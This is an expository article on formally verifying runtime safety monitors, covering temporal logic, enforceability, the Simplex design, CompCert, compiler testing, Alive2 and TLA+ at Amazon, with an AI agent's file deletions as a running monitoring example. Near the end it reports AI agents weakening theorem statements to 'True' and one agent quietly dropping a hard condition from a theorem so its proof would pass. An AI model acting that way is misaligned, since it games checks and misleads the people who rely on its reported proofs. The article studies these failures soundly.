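# Formal verification of runtime safety monitors for autonomous systems

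## What a runtime monitor is and what can be proved about it

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a sequence of events from a system, called the trace, and decides whether it satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of what must hold. Some monitors read the trace while the system runs, and others read a log afterwards. A monitor that runs alongside the system may also be able to block, change or override an action before it takes effect, which is called enforcement. The fallback is whatever takes over at that point, such as a simple controller or a plain refusal.

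The study of such programs has been called "runtime verification" since a workshop in 2001, but it is easily confused with formal verification of a monitor. Runtime verification checks one run of a system against a specification, while formal verification of a monitor is a mathematical proof about the monitor itself, covering every run it could encounter. Such a proof is valuable because monitors matter most when the underlying system cannot be proved correct. In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, discusses aircraft software that learns or replans in flight. DO-178C, the guidance that regulators apply to avionics software, has no provisions for software whose behaviour nobody can predict at certification. A monitor could protect such an aircraft, but Goodloe insists that the monitor itself must be trustworthy.

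In Goodloe's running example, two aircraft must stay a minimum horizontal distance apart, typically 5 nautical miles. When the flight software proposes a manoeuvre, the monitor evaluates a formula over the aircraft's relative position and the relative velocity that the manoeuvre would produce, and reports whether the manoeuvre would maintain that distance. The trace consists of sensor readings and broadcast positions, and the fallback would be a more conservative controller.

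A software example is an AI agent that works on a company's file store through tool calls, which are requests to run external functions. The specification is that the agent deletes an object only after an approval for that object. On the trace "approve 7, delete 7, delete 9", an enforcing monitor allows the deletion of object 7 and refuses the deletion of object 9, with refusal serving as the fallback.

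### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the standard way to combine a monitor with a fallback. A high-performance controller that doesn't have to be trusted runs the system, while a simple, trusted controller stands by as the fallback. The monitor decides which one is in control. Engineers first proposed the architecture for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for upgrading control software while it ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

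Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify a slow bubble sort but not a faster, more complicated program. They run the two in separate virtual machines and give the fast program access to the list only through a small verified object, which lets it reorder items but not add, drop or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the verified object checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or if the fast program doesn't finish before a timer runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, so engineers don't have to prove anything about it. Sha points out that the output would be correct even if a person sorting by hand replaced the fast program.

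Unlike a list, a command to a moving vehicle often can't be checked for correctness before it is used. Sha's monitor therefore checks something weaker, whether the state after the command would still lie within the system's stability margin. It rejects the command if it might lead to instability and otherwise accepts it. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is elaborate software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under its normal controller, the 777 should stay inside the envelope in which the secondary controller is stable.

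According to Sha, engineers must then prove three things: that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, that the simple controller runs within its time limits, and that it works correctly despite every fault their fault model allows.

The switching rule is the hard part, and it has to be designed anew for each system. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that the rule can be no better than the engineers' description of the states from which the trusted controller can still recover. If the system switches too late, the trusted controller cannot save the vehicle, and if it switches too early, the high-performance controller is rarely used. Researchers still choose the design. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems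 with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) plan for vehicles and drones built on large general-purpose neural networks, with a Simplex layer as the part that acts at run time.

### What a finite trace can settle

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up after finitely many events, and no later event can repair it. The deletion rule is a safety property because deleting object 9 without approval violates it, whatever the agent does next. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the agent eventually deletes every object it has approval to delete. No finite trace can refute this requirement, because a missing deletion could still come in the next event. With a deadline, such as "The agent deletes the object within 100 events of the approval", the requirement becomes a safety property,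 because it is violated once 100 events pass without the deletion.

To state such things exactly, people use temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events. The most common variety is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G φ means that φ holds always, F φ that φ holds at some point from now on, and φ U ψ ("until") that ψ happens at some point and φ holds at every step before it. For one object x, the deletion rule reads

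¬delete(x) W approve(x)

W is the "weak until" operator. φ W ψ is shorthand for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, which means that φ holds either until ψ happens or forever. Using U instead would add the unwanted requirement that somebody eventually approve the deletion of x. The formula would also no longer be a safety property, because no finite trace can show that an approval will never come.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use a formula of the same shape, with U, for a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. Their paper deals with an awkward mismatch: LTL describes infinite runs, while a monitor has only a finite trace. Their solution is to allow three verdicts. The verdict on a finite trace is

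- true, if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the formula;
- false, if no infinite continuation does;
- inconclusive, in every other case.

Applied to the deletion rule, this gives an automaton with three states for each object. It starts in "waiting".

| State | on approve(x) | on delete(x) | on any other event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | approved | violated | waiting | inconclusive |
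| approved | approved | approved | approved | true |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | false |

"Approved" and "violated" are traps: once there, the automaton never leaves, and the monitor can stop following that object.

Bauer and colleagues show how to build such an automaton for any LTL formula. Their method translates the formula and its negation into two automata, marks the states in each from which an accepting run still exists, and combines the two. A trace is a violation if the automaton for the formula can no longer continue it, and a success if the automaton for the negation can no longer continue it. In the worst case, the size of the monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But when Bauer and colleagues ran the method on a collection of real specifications in the journal version of the paper, almost all of the monitors had fewer than 100 states and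 transitions.

For some formulas, no monitor can ever reach a verdict of "true" or "false". One example is "the agent asks for a review infinitely often" (G F review). Any finite trace can continue into a run that satisfies this formula or into one that violates it, so the verdict stays inconclusive forever. Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if, after every finite trace, it is still possible to reach a verdict of "true" or "false". Every safety property is monitorable. So is every property that some finite trace must confirm whenever it holds, such as "someone eventually approves object 7", and so are some properties of neither kind. Some logics instead treat a finite trace as a complete run. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues against using those logics for monitoring, because the trace a monitor checks is the beginning of a longer run.

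### What a monitor can enforce

Reporting a violation is easier than preventing one. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a bad one. Such a monitor judges one run at a time, so the policy must be a condition on single runs. It has no information about the future, so it must stop the program at a bad prefix even if some continuation would have satisfied the policy. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. The policies that meet these three conditions are exactly the safety properties, so no monitor of this kind can enforce any other policy.

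Information-flow policies are among the policies a monitor cannot enforce exactly. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent in other runs, had the secret been different. A monitor can only approximate such a policy with a stricter one, such as Schneider's example, which forbids a program to send anything after it has read a file. Schneider writes enforceable policies as security automata, and this one has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The monitor halts the program when it attempts a step for which the automaton has no transition, and "file read" has no transition for a send. Removing the "violated" row from the table above turns the deletion rule into a security automaton. Basin and colleagues (2012) classify all history-dependent access control, including the deletion rule, as enforceable by a monitor.

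The converse of Schneider's result is false, because some safety properties are not enforceable. His example is the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing after it halts the program. If the limit is set in execution steps instead, the rule becomes enforceable, because halting the program stops the count. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes later work that adds this limitation to the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies the same limits to safeguards for AI systems, which can suppress only events under the system's control and can base decisions only on information they observe. In the file store, the monitor can refuse the agent's deletions, but if the storage provider itself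 purges expired objects, the monitor can at best record the loss.

A monitor can also intervene without halting the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* introduces "edit automata", monitors that insert actions into the run or suppress single actions. They can enforce more than safety properties, including some liveness properties, according to the review of the field in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021). For a tool-calling agent, suppressing one call is more useful than halting the whole run, and the refusal of "delete 9" is an example of such suppression.

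All of these results allow for monitors that are too strict. Schneider observes that a monitor that enforces a stricter policy than the intended one also enforces the intended one. In the extreme case, the monitor permits nothing. A monitor that refuses every deletion enforces the deletion rule, so a proof of enforcement does not distinguish it from a useful monitor. Distinguishing them requires either a second theorem, that the monitor permits whatever the policy permits, or a measurement, such as replaying recorded runs of an agent to count the false alarms.

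### Three families of tools

Model checking is an automatic search. It takes a model of the system, which describes its possible states and steps, and a specification, often written in temporal logic. It either confirms that no reachable state or run of the model violates the specification or produces a counterexample, which is a concrete run that does. Engineers value the counterexamples at least as much as the confirmations. The main difficulties are writing the model and dealing with the number of states. In the deletion example, the monitor has to remember whether each object has been approved. With n objects, each "waiting" or "approved", there are 2ⁿ combinations, leaving aside the one extra state for a violation. That makes 8 combinations for 3 objects and about 1.07 billion for 30, before anyone has modelled the agent, the network or the store. A large computer may still get through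 a billion states, but 60 objects give more than a billion billion.

This is the state explosion problem. The monitor avoids it at run time because it follows only one run and needs just 30 bits to record 30 approvals. In *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*, Sánchez, Schneider (a different Schneider) and colleagues (2018) explain that runtime verification applies to systems that model checking cannot handle, but is incomplete because it covers only the runs that actually happen. Checking the monitor itself over all runs brings back the 2ⁿ states and requires abstraction. Approving object 7 should not affect object 9, so it should be enough to check a single arbitrary object, which has two states, but this reduction needs its own justification. If the code compares names carelessly, so that an approval for "7" also unlocks "70", the real monitor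 has a bug that the one-object model lacks.

An SMT solver takes a logical formula over numbers, strings, bit vectors and similar data. It either finds values that make the formula true or establishes that no such values exist, though sometimes it runs out of time without an answer. To prove a property, one asks the solver for a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists. For the deletion monitor, a counterexample would be a set of approved objects and a request to delete some x outside that set for which the code returns "allow". If the solver establishes that there is none, the check in the code is correct for sets of any size, without enumerating states. If the code confuses the names "7" and "70", the solver can return them as a counterexample.

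However, the solver handles only some kinds of mathematics well, and its running times are hard to predict. Goodloe describes a series of theorems about the aircraft separation formula that specialists had proved by hand, with computer assistance. An SMT solver then proved many of them automatically, including the theorem that the formula gives the same answer when the two aircraft swap roles. It could not prove a few theorems that involve continuous mathematics.

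Theorem provers are programs in which people build a proof step by step while a small trusted core checks each step. The user supplies definitions, a theorem and a great deal of guidance, and the resulting proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. For the deletion monitor, we would prove by induction on the length of the trace that the monitor's stored set always contains exactly the objects approved so far. This is true at the start, when the set is empty and nothing has been approved. Each approval adds the approved object to the set, and no other event changes the set or the approvals, so the property holds after every finite trace. Since the monitor allows a deletion only for an object in its set, every deletion it allows has an earlier approval. The argument works for any number of objects, even in a store that never stops growing, although the monitor's set then grows too. Schneider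 noticed that some policies need unbounded memory in principle, but judged that this would rarely matter in practice. Building such proofs takes skilled labour, especially for real code, where the proof also has to deal with every data structure and every error path.

The families overlap in practice. An SMT solver can prove routine steps in a larger proof, and a model checker can find a mistake in a design before anyone spends months trying to prove it correct.

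### Four questions about any proof

Each of these proofs depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply but that the proof itself does not establish. For the deletion monitor, the trusted base includes the core of the theorem prover, the compiler that turns the monitor's source code into machine code, the operating system, the hardware, and the channel that delivers the events. Two proofs with the same main claim can have very different trusted bases, and most of the differences can be found by asking four questions.

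1. Does the specification say what people want? The deletion formula lets one approval last forever. If the agent deletes object 7 and somebody later creates a new object under the same name, the agent may delete that one too. Overwriting an object with an empty file does not count as a deletion at all. Physical systems have the same difficulty. Goodloe asks whether "maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path" is really what an expert means by not hitting pedestrians. A proof tool can show that a specification is consistent, or that it has the consequences people expect. Whether it captures their intention remains a human judgement.

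2. Does the monitor's code implement the specification? Of the four questions, this one suits proof best, because both sides are formal objects. It is also easy to answer only in part. The theorem may concern a model of the code, or the source code and not the machine code, or exact arithmetic where the processor rounds.

3. Does the trace record what really happened, and does every action pass through the monitor? Schneider requires both, and requires in addition that the monitored program cannot tamper with the monitor. His rule against sending after reading a file works only if "send" covers every way of getting a message out, and he warns that some of these may lie "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. An agent that can also run shell commands has a second way to delete files. In embedded systems the trouble is often plainer. Goodloe reports that the data a specification needs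 may be impossible to get at on closed hardware, and that a monitor which samples values at intervals may miss a change between two samples. In his experience this problem sometimes stops a project altogether.

4. Does intervening keep the whole system safe? Refusing a deletion looks harmless, but a refusal halfway through a migration can leave two inconsistent copies of the data. For a vehicle the question can be harder than everything before it. Goodloe thinks that in many domains a provably safe response may be as difficult to construct as the autonomous system itself. He adds that several monitors may trigger conflicting responses at once, and that an attacker who learns to provoke the fallback has found a way to take the system out of service. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) sets out what a safety case for a Simplex design would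 have to contain. It must analyse whatever the untrusted and the trusted parts share, from sensors and power supply to memory and timing, verify that the monitor detects hazards early enough, and show that the fallback can keep the system within its safe states. For a robot that has to brake, this means that the proof must include the physics of stopping.

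## C compilers: CompCert and the testing that followed it

A proof about a monitor's source code only helps if the compiler preserves the meaning of that code. Compilers usually do, but not always. The version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 into machine code that returns true. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports this bug and several hundred others. Much of a monitor's work is comparisons like this one, so a compiler bug could disable a monitor whose source code is correct.

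### What CompCert proves

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes an early version, which translates a large subset of C into code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. The proof and the verified parts of the compiler are written in Coq, a theorem prover now called Rocq.

The theorem concerns the behaviours of programs. A behaviour consists of how a run ends (it terminates, continues forever or "goes wrong", for instance by reading outside an array) and the trace of input and output operations along the way. Write S ⇓ B for "program S can run with behaviour B". If CompCert translates a source program S into a compiled program C without reporting an error, then

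S safe ⟹ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

where "S safe" means that S never goes wrong. So if the source program is safe, the compiled program does only what the source program allows.

Requiring S and C to have exactly the same behaviours would be too strict. The C language does not fix the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression, so a compiler has to choose one. A compiler may also delete a division whose result is unused. If that division was by zero, the compiled program runs normally where the source program would have gone wrong.

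Any specification of behaviour that the source code satisfies therefore also holds for the compiled code. If somebody has proved that the deletion monitor's C code never allows an unapproved deletion, the assembly code that CompCert produces never allows one either. But the monitor's developers also have to prove that their C code never goes wrong, because otherwise the theorem guarantees nothing.

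Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, though it would be as useless as the monitor that refuses every deletion. He leaves it to testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

### The proof of a single pass

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages, each with its own formal semantics. Each pass has its own correctness proof, and because the property above is transitive, these proofs combine into a correctness proof for the full translation.

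Register allocation is a good pass to look at because its proof fits in a few paragraphs. Before this pass, a program can use as many variables as it likes. Afterwards, the variables have to share the processor's few registers, with any overflow going into memory. Consider this three-line program, with inputs x and y:

1. a := x + y
2. b := a × x
3. return b

Two registers are enough. Put x and b in R1, and y and a in R2. The compiled program is then "R2 := R1 + R2; R1 := R2 × R1; return R1". For x = 3 and y = 4, the two runs look like this:

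| Before line | Variables | Registers | Variables still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 3, y = 4 | R1 = 3, R2 = 4 | x, y |
| 2 | x = 3, y = 4, a = 7 | R1 = 3, R2 = 7 | x, a |
| 3 | x = 3, y = 4, a = 7, b = 21 | R1 = 21, R2 = 7 | b |

Before line 2, y is 4 but its register holds 7. This is harmless because the program never reads y again. Compiler writers call a variable "live" at a point if the program may still read its current value. The proof relates a state of the source program to a state of the compiled program if both are at the same line with the same memory, and every live variable has the same value as its register.

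The proof then has to show that each step preserves this relation. Suppose an instruction computes r from some arguments. The arguments are live beforehand, so their registers hold the right values and both programs compute the same result. The compiled program writes this result into r's register. This cannot overwrite another variable v that the program still needs, because r and v are then live at the same time, and the allocation must give such variables different registers. (If r is not live afterwards, the compiler drops the instruction.) Similar arguments cover the other kinds of instruction. By induction, the relation holds for the whole run, so the two programs produce the same trace.

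This is a simulation proof, a technique CompCert uses throughout. In this pass, one step of the source program always corresponds to one step of the compiled program, while other passes need several steps. The proof goes from source to compiled program, although the theorem goes the other way. Leroy can reverse the direction because he treats both programs as deterministic, so the compiled program has no behaviour other than the one the proof has already matched.

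The compiler chooses registers with a well-known heuristic that is hard to prove correct, so Leroy left the heuristic unverified and wrote a small verified checker for its results. The checker confirms, among other things, that variables which are live at the same time have different registers, and compilation stops if it finds a mistake. Sha's sorting example works on the same principle.

CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler's algorithms account for 14% of those lines, the semantics of the languages for 10% and the correctness proof for 76%. In a small set of benchmarks, programs compiled with CompCert ran on average 12% slower than those compiled with GCC at optimisation level 2.

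CompCert's trusted base was still considerable. Leroy lists the formal semantics of C and of PowerPC assembly, the parser, the assembler and linker, the tools that turned the Coq code into an executable compiler, and Coq itself. He considers the semantics the most delicate item and Coq the least worrying.

### What random testing found

Yang and colleagues tested this list with Csmith, a program they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each generated program with several compilers and compared the results, so they didn't need to know the correct output in advance. Each program prints a checksum of its global variables when it finishes. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which.

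The vote is meaningful only if each program has exactly one correct result. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a compiled program may do anything. It also listed 52 points on which compilers may choose freely. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of C++ deal with this problem. Csmith analyses each new piece of code as it generates it, discards any whose behaviour could be undefined, and wraps risky arithmetic in functions that check for overflow.

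In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The most common cause was a faulty check of the condition under which an optimisation is correct. For example, LLVM compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers and therefore shortened "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3", which is wrong for x = 0.

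CompCert also had bugs, including six that made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in the part of the front end that had no proof. One made the compiled code evaluate `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although the expression is always true in C because the comparison is signed. In response, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part of the compiler to cover the kind of type conversion involved.

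Two other bugs came from the formal semantics. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes on the stack, a number too large for the instruction's signed 16-bit field. The proof succeeded anyway because the semantics of PowerPC assembly did not include this limit. In this case the assembler rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would. Testing also found a handful of crashes.

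Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation passes, though they found them in those of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could not make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code. This is strong evidence, but Csmith could not have found bugs involving floating-point numbers, strings, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation, because it did not generate programs that used them. Yang and colleagues estimate that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines. This kind of testing seems to be one of the best ways for a team to find weaknesses in its trusted base.

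### Checking one compilation at a time

Few projects can start again with a compiler designed for proof. LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++, and Lopes and Regehr, in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, consider it too difficult to recover the algorithms from such code in order to verify them. Translation validation avoids this problem by proving, for each run of the compiler, that the output means the same as the input. Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) does this for LLVM's optimisations. It uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the optimised version of a function does something the original could not have done.

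Take the rewrite of "x + 1 > x" into "true", for 8-bit signed numbers, which run from −128 to 127. If addition wraps round at the top, Alive2's question amounts to:

Is there an x with (x + 1 > x) = false?

The solver answers x = 127, because 127 + 1 wraps to −128. The rewrite is wrong. But signed overflow is undefined in C, and LLVM records this by attaching a flag called nsw ("no signed wrap") to the addition. With the flag, an overflow yields "poison", a special value that an optimisation may replace with anything. Inputs that overflow therefore no longer count against the rewrite, and the question becomes:

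Is there an x ≠ 127 with (x + 1 > x) = false?

There isn't, so the rewrite is valid. This is why Alive2 checks for "refinement" rather than equality, which means the optimised function may be better defined than the original but never less defined.

The same flag can make a correct-looking rewrite invalid. LLVM changed the sum ((a + b) + c) + d into (a + c) + (b + d) so that the processor could do two additions at once. The original additions all carried the nsw flag, and the new ones kept it. For example, the variables could be signed 8-bit integers with a = c = 100 and b = d = −100. The original sum goes from 0 to 100 and back to 0 without overflowing. In the new version, a + c is 200, which overflows, so the result is poison instead of 0. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by dropping the flag from the new additions. The sums a + c and b + d then wrap to −56 and 56, and the total is 0.

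Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests, which LLVM normally passes, and reported 47 new bugs. Developers had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared. Some bugs came from disagreement about what LLVM's intermediate language means. The language is defined in an English document, which allowed at least five readings of one common instruction, and several of those readings were in use in different parts of the compiler. The work led to eight changes to the document.

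Alive2 limits what it checks to keep its solver queries manageable. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and misses any bug that needs more iterations. Memory is harder still because a pointer might refer to any object that exists at that moment, and the solver has to consider all of these cases, as Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*. Alive2 also assumes that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, which is false if the program has passed their addresses on. To see how much these limits matter, Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs chosen at random, and it caught 29. It missed five because of the assumption about local variables, one because the bug needed about 65,000 loop iterations, and one because the bug involved an infinite loop.

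Coverage was much lower on complete applications. When Lopes and colleagues compiled the SQLite database, LLVM's optimisations produced about 12,200 changed functions for Alive2 to check. It proved 2,314 of the changes correct and flagged 38 as wrong. Most of the rest timed out or involved features it did not support.

Leroy shows that translation validation can give the same guarantee as a verified compiler, provided that the validator is itself verified and compilation fails whenever it cannot confirm the result. Alive2 has not been verified, and making compilation fail whenever it cannot confirm a change would be impractical, because the compiler would reject four fifths of the changes in SQLite. Alive2's trusted base includes 23,000 lines of C++ and the SMT solver Z3, in which Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could produce wrong answers. It is still a practical way to find bugs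 in LLVM, because it needs no changes to the compiler and checks the unit tests in about two and a half hours on an 8-core machine. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, by Berger, Briles and colleagues, later extended the approach to the part of LLVM that generates code for 64-bit ARM processors.

### Proofs written by AI

In 2026, AI systems began to do much of the labour that CompCert had required. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a port of CompCert's core from the Rocq theorem prover to Lean. The core is 149,038 lines in its current version for x86-64 processors. One expert directed many AI agents in parallel, and the port took about six weeks. The expert sent 1,071 messages, only three of which gave technical direction. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. As in CompCert, the theorem does not cover parsing, assembling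 or linking.

The agents also made a mistake that a theorem prover cannot catch. They first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most proofs for later. Other agents compared the result with the original and found that 1,091 theorem statements had become "True". Lean had accepted the files because "True" is a valid statement and easy to prove. Reviewing and repairing the translation took about 59% of the recorded AI usage.

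*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes the same kind of failure on a smaller scale. Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code, a programming agent, to prove a pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Coq's own language. The agent produced 7,783 lines of proof in about 96 hours, working from a proof of a similar pass that had taken human experts several months. The result covers only programs that terminate; the standard technique for programs that run forever does not work on this pass. The agent at first quietly removed the difficult condition from the theorem and proved what was left. Paraskevopoulou noticed when a later proof needed the missing part.

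Theorem statements that claim too much are less dangerous than those that claim too little. In the Lean port, one theorem had lost two of its assumptions and was false without them. The agents could not prove it, found a counterexample and restored the assumptions. A statement that claims too little can still be proved, so somebody has to read it to notice the problem. AI has greatly reduced the work of producing proofs, at least where a good model already exists, but anyone who commissions a proof about a monitor this way should expect a large part of the effort to go into checking the theorem statement.

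### Whether a monitor's specification is given

Compilers are "complicated programs with a simple specification", Leroy (2011) writes in *Verifying a compiler*. The specification relates the mathematical meaning of the source program to that of the compiled program, and neither meaning depends on the compiler. But Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert's semantics of C, explains on the website of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that the semantics is part of the specification and also needed checking. One way she and her colleagues checked it was to write it in different styles and prove the versions equivalent. Still, they had a published standard to work from, and millions of C programmers who broadly agree on what it means.

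Part of verifying a monitor is proving that the C code agrees with the deletion rule it implements. This is possible because the rule, written in temporal logic, and the code both have exact meanings. CopilotVerifier, a tool for NASA's drone monitors, proves this agreement separately for each monitor it compiles. Translation validation suits monitors better than it suits LLVM, because a monitor is one small program and its developers can practically rewrite the parts that the solver cannot handle.

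The C standard defines what happens when a program adds 1 to an unsigned number, but no standard defines what a monitor should count as deleting a file. CompCert's theorem doesn't cover whether the source program was what the programmer wanted, and a compiler isn't expected to ensure that. But a monitor with the wrong formula fails at its job even if every step from the formula to the machine code has been proved correct.

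Csmith's method would not find the mistake either. It works because many teams have implemented the same standard independently, whereas two monitors built from the same wrong formula would agree on every trace. To test the formula, people need a judgement that doesn't come from it. For example, they could go through recorded runs of the agent and mark the deletions that should not have happened.

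## Distributed systems: TLA+ at Amazon and the gap between design and code

Correctly compiled code can still go wrong when several copies of it run at once. A cloud service runs on many machines that exchange messages, and the order of their steps varies between runs. A monitor for a busy file store has the same problem when two of its processes share data. Some of the worst bugs are then in the design, so even code that implements the design perfectly will contain them. TLA+ is a language for describing designs precisely enough for a model checker to search them for such bugs. Leslie Lamport introduced it in 1999. He had earlier designed Paxos, a widely used algorithm for keeping copies of data consistent.

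### States, actions and invariants

TLA+ treats a system as a state machine. A state gives every variable a value. An action is a formula that relates the variables before a step to the variables after it, which carry a prime, so left′ = left − 1 means that the step lowers "left" by one. A specification usually has the form

Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

where □ means "always", like the G of linear temporal logic. Init describes the possible starting states, and Next is the list of possible actions, joined by "or". A run satisfies the formula if it starts in a state that Init allows and each step is either one of the actions or leaves all the variables unchanged. Lamport allowed these idle steps so that a more detailed description of the same system, with extra steps in between, can still satisfy the specification. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state, which makes it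 a safety property.

Suppose the rule for the file store is now that each approval lets the agent delete one file. The monitor keeps the number of unused approvals in "left" and counts the deletions it has allowed in "allowed". There is one approval, the agent requests two deletions at the same moment, and two processes of the monitor, A and B, handle one request each. In slightly simplified notation, which omits variables that stay the same, each process p has two actions:

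- Read(p): step[p] = "start" ∧ seen′[p] = left ∧ step′[p] = "read"
- Decide(p): step[p] = "read" ∧ step′[p] = "done" ∧ (IF seen[p] > 0 THEN left′ = seen[p] − 1 ∧ allowed′ = allowed + 1 ELSE left′ = left ∧ allowed′ = allowed)

The invariant is allowed ≤ 1. If A finishes before B starts, B reads 0 and refuses. But the two processes can also take turns:

| Step | left | seen by A | seen by B | allowed |
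|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| A reads | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| B reads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A decides | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B decides | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

B decides on the basis of an old value, and the agent deletes two files with one approval.

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, finds such runs by exhaustive search. It begins with the starting states and computes every state reachable in one action, then in two, and continues outwards, skipping states it has already seen. It checks the invariant in each new state. Because it checks states reachable in fewer actions first, the counterexample it reports is as short as possible. The example has 13 reachable states, and only the last one in the table violates the invariant.

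The fix is to merge Read and Decide into one action, so that no other process can act in between. That leaves four reachable states, all of which satisfy the invariant. In the real monitor, a programmer has to get the same effect with a lock or a database transaction, and TLC does not check whether they did.

TLC also needs a finite model, so engineers fix the number of processes, approvals and so on, and the result holds only for those numbers. TLA+ has a proof system for models of any size, but the Amazon and Microsoft engineers discussed below relied on TLC.

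### What Amazon's engineers found

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, began using formal specification and model checking in 2011. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, report that they had by then applied TLA+ to 10 large systems. They give details for some of the more complex ones:

| Service | Part that engineers modelled | Lines | Result |
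|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | background redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (disks for virtual machines) | volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | lock-free data structure | 223 | more confidence, but one liveness bug missed |
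| Internal lock manager | replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug |

The engineers missed the liveness bug because they had only checked safety properties.

DynamoDB is the best-documented case. Tim Rath, who created its replication mechanism, had tested the code with simulated network faults and run it for long periods under heavy load. He had also written detailed informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines, TLC found that DynamoDB could lose data if failures and recovery steps interleaved with other processing in a particular order. The shortest trace showing the bug had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it, and Rath is convinced that more of them would not have found it.

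An unlikely sequence of 35 steps can still occur at AWS's scale. S3 was already handling 1.1 million requests per second at the time, and at that rate a one-in-a-billion event happens about every 15 minutes. According to Newcombe and colleagues, AWS engineers had seen many combinations of events at least as complicated as this one.

Fixes need checking too. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 version of the report, describes an algorithm whose bug had surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix. With the fix added to the specification, TLC found another way the same problem could occur, and the team had to design a stronger fix.

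These reports come from the people who brought TLA+ to Amazon, and there was no comparison group. Still, the bugs were specific and serious, and finding them doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the specification. Two engineers independently specified one new algorithm in quite different styles, and both found the same critical bug. Use of TLA+ also spread. Conference slides by Amazon Web Services (2023) report that a search of Amazon's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, and slides from the following year list Aurora, DynamoDB, Lambda and EBS among the services where engineers still used the language.

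### What the models left out

Newcombe and colleagues acknowledge limits to what they can do with TLA+, one of which concerns overload. When a server slows down for a moment, its clients time out and resend their requests, which slows it further. The system never gets stuck in the logical sense, but customers can't use it. Engineers could specify an upper limit on response time in TLA+, but AWS's disks, operating systems and networks don't guarantee one. As of their 2014 report, Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict this kind of collapse from a model.

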